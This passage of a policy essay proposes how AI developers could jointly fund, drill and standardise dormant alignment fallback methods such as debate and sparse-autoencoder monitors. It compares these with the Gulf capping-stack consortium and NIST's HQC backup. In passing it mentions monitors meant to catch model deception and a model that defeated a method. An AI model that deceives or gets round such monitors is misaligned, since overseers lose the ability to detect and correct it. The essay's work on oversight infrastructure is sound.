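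An interim version was ready by February 2011. Its most important part is a *capping stack*, a 100-ton device that a crew lowers onto a damaged well to shut off the oil or divert it to ships. BP, which had operated the Macondo well, joined and contributed equipment, and five more companies followed. Martin Massey, MWCC's chief executive, on loan from ExxonMobil, said in *Testimony on “Gulf of Mexico”* (2011) that the ten members had drilled about 70% of the Gulf's deepwater wells between 2007 and 2009.

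Under the 2010 plan, each member would pay a pro rata share of development and operating costs, and other companies would pay fees based on how much they drilled in the Gulf. Massey (2011) told a federal advisory committee that by July 2011 the ten members had equal shares and equal votes and had invested more than $1 billion. If they also split the costs equally, each had invested about $100 million. According to the Marine Well Containment Company, a nonmember can buy access for a single well and cite the system when it applies for a drilling permit.

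US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require a function test of each capping stack every quarter and a pressure test twice a year. An independent third party must watch the pressure tests, as must the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), if it is available.

BSEE also orders drills without warning. For the first, in July 2012, its officials arrived at MWCC's office, according to the trade magazine E&P. MWCC had held 20 exercises with its members that year, and BSEE announced that MWCC's capping stack had passed. BSEE (2023) describes two more drills in May 2023. Chevron and a smaller company, Beacon Offshore Energy, each had to fetch a capping stack from storage in Texas, take it out to sea and fit it to a simulated wellhead under about 6,000 feet of water. Beacon took just under four days and Chevron just under five. BSEE ordered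 these drills partly because experienced people in both industry and government had left their roles since 2012.

Other operators formed a second consortium, HWCG. Its members include two thirds of the deepwater operators in the Gulf, according to HWCG's *Consortium Profile*, and they promise to help each other in an emergency. More than 250 people took part in its eighth annual drill, World Oil reported.

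### Would the companies have paid without the rule?

Before BSEE will approve a deepwater drilling permit, US regulations also require the operator to show that it can get and deploy containment equipment. If the well design changes or the equipment goes out of service, BSEE has to reassess.

The four founders made their pledge before the rule took its present form in 2016, but they were already thinking about permission to drill. The October 2010 presentation said the project met the government's expectations for resuming drilling safely. By April 2011 a containment requirement was in force, and Massey told Congress that regulators had issued permits to companies relying on MWCC's system. The industry had drilled more than 14,000 deepwater wells around the world before Macondo, but it built this system only after that disaster.

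The first $1 billion might therefore have arrived without a formal rule, because the companies wanted to get back to work and the spill had embarrassed the whole industry. Later funding is harder to explain that way. A company that has never had a blowout has little reason of its own to keep paying for a capping stack, and one that drills a single well has even less. Operators formed both consortia to meet the access requirement and share its cost, according to World Oil. Most of the continuing funding probably depends on that rule. MWCC still had nine members when it recently upgraded its equipment, according to AOG Digital's *MWCC Partners with W-Industries On A Multi-Million Dollar Project*. The Core Infrastructure Initiative also began with pledges from rival companies after a disaster, but no rule required anyone to keep paying, and it supported OpenSSL's staff for only three years.

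Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would have to show, before training or releasing a model above a certain size, that it has access to a set of maintained fallback methods, that each has passed a recent drill, and that people who can install them are on call. A major change in the model's architecture would trigger a new assessment, as a change in a well's design does. The developer could maintain the methods itself, join a consortium or pay for access one model at a time. The rule would give dormant methods customers who need them every year, which they now lack.

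Requiring developers to have access to fallback methods would be premature today, because these methods are much harder to test than a capping stack. In the 2023 drills, the crews pressurised each stack to 12,500 pounds per square inch to simulate a real well, but nobody knows the equivalent test for debate. If a government imposed the requirement now, developers would probably buy the cheapest certificate, and the methods behind it might not work. It makes more sense for developers to start a voluntary fund, and for governments to consider a rule once the fund's drills have shown what a good test looks like.

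### Splitting the bill

Suppose five developers share the $1 million yearly cost of maintaining one method. As in the earlier example, upkeep prevents an expected $5 million a year in losses from delay. The five developers would bear 40% of those losses between them, in different proportions, and other people would bear the rest. This example leaves out the small saving on rebuilding, and all its figures are invented.

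| Developer | Yearly benefit | Equal dues | Dues by revenue | Dues by training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the market leader | $800,000 | $200,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| B, its closest rival | $600,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 | $250,000 |
| C, which trains very large models but sells less | $400,000 | $200,000 | $150,000 | $350,000 |
| D, a smaller company | $150,000 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
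| E, a start-up | $50,000 | $200,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

No developer would pay the full $1 million alone, but together they gain twice what they spend. Equal dues are the simplest option and suit companies of similar size, like MWCC's members. Here, equal dues would cost D and E more than those two gain, so both would leave. The other three would then pay about $333,000 each, which is still worthwhile for each, though only barely for C.

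Dues based on revenue leave everyone better off in this example. But a company such as Google earns most of its money from things other than AI, so the members would have to agree on what counts as AI revenue, and each would argue for the definition that lowered its dues.

Charging by training compute, the computing power a company uses to train its models, is closer to MWCC's plan, which charged non-members by how much they drilled. Training compute roughly tracks how much risk each company creates. Developers keep their figures confidential, but an auditor could check them and tell the other members only each company's share. However, a company that found a way to train equally dangerous models with less compute would pay less.

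A mix of flat and compute-based dues might work best. If each member paid $20,000 and the other $900,000 were split according to compute, E would pay $38,000 and C $335,000, and all five would still gain. Members should have equal votes whatever they pay, as they do at MWCC, so that the largest payer doesn't control the fund.

### What only developers can supply

Money may be the easiest thing for developers to provide. OpenAI said when it announced its gift that companies like it are best placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, and that outsiders are often better at exploratory and conceptual work. That is a sensible division of labour for new research, but when a method developed outside has to run on a private model, the developer's own staff usually have to finish porting and testing it.

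The oil companies filled a similar gap by lending people. According to ExxonMobil, full-time BP technical staff who had worked on the spill joined the team building the shared system. BP knew the most about dealing with a spill because it had suffered one. Engineers at developers that paused training in 2026 also know what they looked for in those weeks and could not find. A fund would benefit from borrowing one of them for six months.

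The shared team doesn't need to see a developer's training code, which is among the developer's most valuable property and which it will not show to a team its rivals pay for. The team can work on open-weight models, and each developer's own engineers can try the method on their private model, then report whether it worked, how many days it took and what the documentation left out. Where outside help is essential, developers could follow the 2012 oil drill, in which Shell played the company whose well had blown out and MWCC sent its own people into Shell's command centre. Anthropic and OpenAI have said they will embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*. They could admit a specialist in a dormant method on the same terms.

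A developer may still not want rivals to know which methods it has dropped, or that its model defeated one of them. In a fund with five members, even anonymous results would be easy to trace. Developers could report to the fund's panel in confidence, which would give the panel what it needs to choose methods, but the public would learn less.

### Competition law and the White House accord

Competing developers who discuss safety together risk being accused of collusion. Amodei has asked the US government for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that developers can coordinate on the pace of AI development. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that want antitrust exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He fears they could use coordination to keep competitors out. The Center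 for AI Safety, a nonprofit, reports that a lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products.

Paying jointly for upkeep looks much less legally risky than the conduct the lawsuit alleges. The fund would not set prices or limit what anyone builds, and it would keep published methods available to companies outside it. It could reduce the risk further by letting any developer join on the same terms and selling access to those that don't, as MWCC does. Members should not agree to delay a model until a method is ready, because that would be close to the alleged agreement to slow down. Each company should also remain free to reject a method. Courts and regulators have not ruled on such a fund, so its founders would still want a formal opinion before they start.

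The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Donald Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, contains nothing on shared safety research or joint funding. Under its voluntary commitments, listed in Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside evaluator and have an independent board committee oversee all this. The accord makes each company responsible for the safety of its own technology, which suggests separate funding rather than a common fund.

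The accord commits the companies to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which is its most useful provision for upkeep. The Center for AI Safety suggests that this commitment might in practice serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. That seems optimistic, since the accord has no legal force and the lawsuit is against companies that signed it. But developers could use the meetings to propose a fund with the government's knowledge. Microsoft, a founder of the Frontier Model Forum, would be missing, because its chief executive attended the White House event but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

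### Who chooses, and what happens when a member leaves

Developers who pay for a fund will want to choose its methods, and they have reasons to choose badly. Debate costs much more to run than a monitor for a few known concepts, so a committee of developers would tend to maintain the monitor and drop debate, even if debate was more likely to work when the monitor failed. The committee might also avoid any method whose success would embarrass a member.

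An independent panel should therefore make the choice. OpenAI has already accepted similar terms by funding the Alignment Project without a say in the selection. The oil companies don't control their examinations either, because BSEE decides when to hold a drill.

But members of a voluntary fund can leave if they dislike a choice, and one departure can cause others. Suppose A leaves the fund that charges by training compute. The other four have to cover its $300,000, and C's bill rises from $350,000 to $500,000, more than the $400,000 it gains. If C then leaves, B's bill rises to about $714,000, more than its $600,000 benefit, and the fund collapses. Until the collapse, A would have kept its $800,000 benefit without paying.

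The contract can slow this down. Members could pay a year in advance and give two years' notice, giving the fund time to recruit a replacement or move the method into an archive at a tenth of the cost. The fund could also stop providing its staff and drill results to companies that leave, though it can't take back a published method. It should also be able to continue if the institution running it closes. When the Meridian Institute, which ran the AI Safety Fund, announced in 2025 that it was closing, the grants continued because the Frontier Model Forum took over.

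### Voluntary dues or a compulsory levy?

A *levy* is a charge that the law requires every company in an industry to pay for a particular purpose. A levy would stop A from leaving and free riding on the others, and it could be very small. If developers together spent $20 billion a year on training compute (another invented figure), a levy of 0.05% would raise $10 million, enough to fully maintain ten methods at the earlier price.

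Voluntary dues could start much sooner, since three or four companies could agree on them without legislation, but some developers would not pay. When ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined a declaration on common technical standards in November, Google and Meta did not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

A US levy looks unlikely for now. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted a standards body with federal oversight, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The accord's commitments could still become law, but none of them involves paying for anything jointly. A levy in one country would also miss developers elsewhere, and a government might spend the proceeds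 on something else, as Congress did with the money from the oil reserve.

The larger weakness of a levy is that it only collects money. A developer could pay its 0.05% every year without ever giving maintainers access to its models, so the methods might not work on them when needed. The oil industry's access rule avoids this by requiring each operator to show that the shared equipment would work on its own well, which gives the operator a reason to care whether it does. The rule leaves the companies to decide how to share the cost.

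Developers could adopt a weaker version of the access rule themselves. Each member would commit to having its own engineers try one of the fund's methods on its newest model every year, and to publishing whether they had. A trial might take two engineers a month. Members would also learn from these reports which developers had stopped taking part, probably well before those developers stopped paying.

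## What can standards bodies contribute?

A fund for dormant methods, or a rule requiring developers to keep fallbacks ready, needs an exact description of each method and a test that everyone accepts. Standards bodies specialise in producing both. They have very little money to pay researchers, but they can make a method easier to maintain and sometimes give companies a reason to want it.

### Who pays for standards

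The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is a government agency funded by Congress, and its publications are free. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) relies on subscriptions from national standards bodies and on sales of its standards. It writes its AI standards with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which has similar sources of income. The European bodies CEN and CENELEC rely on members' fees and some funding from the European Commission.

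The largest cost of writing standards is experts' time, which falls outside standards bodies' budgets. Most of the experts work for companies, universities or governments, which pay their salaries while they sit on committees. A company has good reason to send an expert on a technique it uses, but nobody has a commercial reason to send one for a method that no developer uses. Selling the standard would raise little money, because few people would buy it.

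### How NIST chose a backup

Public-key encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve the ones in common use, so in December 2016 NIST asked cryptographers for replacements. In August 2024 NIST published its main choice, ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public network. ML-KEM relies on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

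In March 2025 NIST added a second method, HQC, as a backup in case someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM, which relies on different mathematics (NIST, 2025). HQC uses error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that a receiver can repair damage to it. The sender encodes the message and hides it with random errors. The receiver's secret key cancels most of these errors, leaving few enough for the code to correct.

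Most of HQC's designers work at French universities, and a few work at companies. One of those companies, SandboxAQ, publicised its contribution when NIST announced its choice of HQC, according to Quantum Computing Report (2025). NIST ran the selection like a competition without prize money. Teams submitted designs and other cryptographers tried to break them. Employers and research grants presumably covered most of the cost.

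Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2025), in *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization Process*, credit the designers and outside analysts with making the selection possible, but NIST's own staff did a lot of work too. The report has 17 authors at NIST, who thank five more colleagues there. If those 22 people spent a quarter of their time on the project, their work would cost between five and six full-time salaries a year, although the project covered many algorithms besides HQC.

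NIST took four candidates into the last round in July 2022, all based on different mathematics from ML-KEM. Early in the round, researchers showed that one of them, SIKE, was insecure, and its designers told people to stop using it. SIKE had been under public examination for more than four years. If NIST had picked a backup in 2021 and stopped looking, it might have picked an insecure one.

The choice then came down to HQC and BIKE, two methods based on similar mathematics. BIKE was more compact, with encrypted messages about a third the size of HQC's. But both methods occasionally fail to decrypt a legitimate message, and if this happens too often, an attacker can use the failures to recover the key. Researchers had found errors in BIKE's estimated failure rate as late as the final round, while HQC's estimates had stayed stable. NIST chose HQC because it understood that method's failures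 better, which is also a sensible basis for choosing a dormant alignment method.

One standards body can adopt a method that another turns down. NIST dropped the fourth candidate, Classic McEliece, partly because few people had asked for it. ISO was also already considering it, and NIST didn't want to create a second, incompatible version. Classic McEliece builds on a design from 1978 and needs very large public keys, about 261,000 bytes at the lowest security level compared with 2,249 for HQC. Post-Quantum, a company that helped develop Classic McEliece and sells products that use it, has since announced that ISO adopted it.

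### What NIST maintains, and who pays for testing

After choosing a method, NIST has to specify it precisely enough that programmers working independently can write compatible software. In the discussion thread *Update of HQC*, for example, a contributor asked NIST to allow only one format for HQC's secret keys, reporting that the two formats allowed by the ML-KEM standard had caused confusion and possibly security flaws.

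NIST also maintains reference tests, which pair fixed inputs with the exact outputs a correct program must produce. Companies that want a cryptographic product certified hire an accredited private laboratory to test it and pay NIST a fee, because federal agencies generally have to buy certified products. OpenSSL's customers paid for the same kind of certificate. But no vendor can get HQC certified until NIST finishes the standard, so testing fees contribute nothing in the years when the backup most needs support.

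### The backup when people wanted it

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM. The attack works only on extremely large versions of those problems, and Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the deployed standards are far too small for it to help. But it exploits the kind of algebraic structure that makes ML-KEM efficient, and other researchers may improve it. Anthropic said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*.

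The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of outside cryptographers, advised everyone to keep moving to the new standards. In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), it also urged NIST and other bodies to prioritise standardising more varied methods, even less efficient ones. Two days later, US security agencies announced that AI companies had privately reported other discoveries affecting some encryption now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and did not name the algorithms, and NIST did not name them in its statement the next day, according to Soghoian (2026) in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

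NIST had expected to publish a draft standard for HQC about a year after its announcement, and a final one in 2027. By 2 December, almost nine months after the draft was due, the news list on NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* page still did not include one. NIST's October report on the transition describes the HQC standard as under development and mentions no plans for another backup of this kind, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

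Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, praises NIST's process as an example of preparing for failure. NIST did start looking for alternatives years before anyone needed one, but the backup for ML-KEM does not yet have a draft standard, even though ML-KEM already protects connections in Chrome and Safari and messages on Signal and iMessage.

It is unclear why HQC is late. NIST's other work since March 2025 includes guidance on using these methods, nine candidates for new digital signatures and the transition report. People are waiting for each of these, and a backup is easy to postpone while the main method works. In April 2025, Daniel Bernstein, one of the designers of Classic McEliece, complained on his blog (cr.yp.to, 2025) that NIST was heading for at least six signature standards but had only one for encryption.

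### Demand goes to the first choice

Governments can create demand for a standard by requiring it. US agencies must adopt quantum-resistant key exchange for their most sensitive systems by the end of 2030, and quantum-resistant signatures a year later, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*. Agencies can meet the key exchange deadline with ML-KEM, without using HQC.

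Even a finished backup standard can have far fewer users than hoped if one large buyer's rules exclude it. Since August 2024, NIST has had a second signature standard, SLH-DSA, whose security doesn't depend on lattices. Its signatures are 7,856 to 49,856 bytes long, compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for the main standard. Bureaucracy Times reports that the National Security Agency doesn't approve SLH-DSA for any use in national security systems, although it allows other methods of the same type for signing software.

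MeriTalk also reports NIST's estimate that past changes of encryption took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use. If HQC's standard appears in 2027 and follows that pattern, it will be fully in place between 2037 and 2047. A standard shortens activation time only if existing systems can accept a replacement, so CIRG recommends designing them to let engineers swap methods quickly. An AI developer could similarly build its training system so that a different monitor can be attached, and test the connection with a dormant one.

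The public contest may be the most useful thing to copy from NIST. Academic researchers get little credit for confirming that an old alignment method still works, but a cryptographer who breaks a NIST candidate can publish the result and become well known. If NIST or a safety institute listed five dormant methods and invited researchers to defeat them on current open models, a successful attack would earn the same kind of credit. NIST allowed only minor changes to the candidates during the last round, so everyone was attacking the same designs. The contest would still need paid staff, and it would probably produce little once researchers lost interest in a method.

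### Where AI standards stand

Most published AI standards cover how organisations manage AI. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), sets requirements for policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A company can be certified under it without showing that any particular alignment method works. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is voluntary guidance on identifying, measuring and managing risks.

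The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards to support the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Once the Commission accepts such a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The request covers risk management, data, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity and quality management. The two bodies missed their original 2025 deadline. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, dealt with quality management.

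Some ISO/IEC documents are more technical, such as those on assessing whether a neural network's answers stay stable when its inputs change slightly. These assessments are closer to alignment methods, but a model can give stable answers while pursuing the wrong goal. None of these standards specifies debate, SAE monitoring or anything comparable.

Neither the November declaration on common technical standards nor the White House accord commits anyone to standardising a method. The companies that joined them have little reason to propose a method that none of them uses.

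### Can an alignment method be standardised?

A program that implements ML-KEM correctly gives the right output for every test input, on any computer and in any year. A debate between two AI models produces a different transcript each time, and different judges may reach different verdicts. A monitor built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) depends on the model whose activations it reads.

Encryption has less of an advantage here than it seems to, because reference tests show that a program follows the specification, not that the method is secure. A perfect implementation of SIKE would have passed every such test and still been insecure. Confidence in an encryption method comes from years of failed attacks, and that evidence accumulates because the attacks are all on the same algorithm. Evidence about an alignment method, however, becomes partly outdated with each new model, so upkeep includes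 revalidation.

A standard could still fix some parts of a method, and leave the rest to the people who apply it.

| Part | Debate | SAE monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Number of rounds, what the judge may read, whether debaters may concede | How to record activations, train the SAE and choose features |
| Reference material | A set of questions with known answers | A small open model, a trained SAE and sample texts |
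| Exact test answers | None, because verdicts vary | Expected feature values for the reference model, within a small tolerance |
| Measure of success | Judges' accuracy compared with consultancy | Detection rate compared with a linear probe |
| Redone for each model | Debaters and any AI judges | The SAE, the choice of layer and the alarm thresholds |

The SAE monitor is somewhat like encryption software in that an engineer can quickly test a new installation. The engineer could run the code on the reference model and know within minutes whether it works. This test would not show whether the monitor catches deception in a frontier model, so a payer should never accept it as proof of readiness.

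Debate would benefit more from a fixed procedure, because the early experiments differed in their rules as well as their results. If each team also ran one standard version, later readers could tell whether a new result came from better models or different rules.

### The risk of keeping a method too long

Standards often outlive the methods they describe. For example, SHA-1 is a NIST standard for producing a short fingerprint of a file. In 2005 researchers described a way to find two files with the same fingerprint faster than should have been possible, and in 2017 another team produced such a pair. NIST plans to end the use of SHA-1 by the end of 2030. ISO normally reviews a standard every five years, long enough for several generations of AI models to be released and replaced.

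NIST retires algorithms slowly because many working systems depend on them. Nothing depends on a dormant alignment method, so a standards body could withdraw one the day after a failed drill. If a law required a particular method, however, developers might keep spending money and computing power on it after it became obsolete, and regulators might take their compliance as evidence of safety. Laws should therefore require a test result and let the developer choose the method.

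A free, numbered specification with an expiry date, perhaps from NIST or a safety institute, makes more sense for debate or SAE monitoring than a full international standard, which would be premature for now. The method's own maintainers would be the main authors. The specification could lapse after 18 months unless someone had run the method on a recent open model and published the results. The body could also copy the labels in NIST's transition plan, under which a "deprecated" algorithm is still permitted if its users accept some risk, and a "disallowed" one may no longer be used to protect new data. A developer looking for a fallback during an 11-day pause could then quickly see which methods someone had tested recently.
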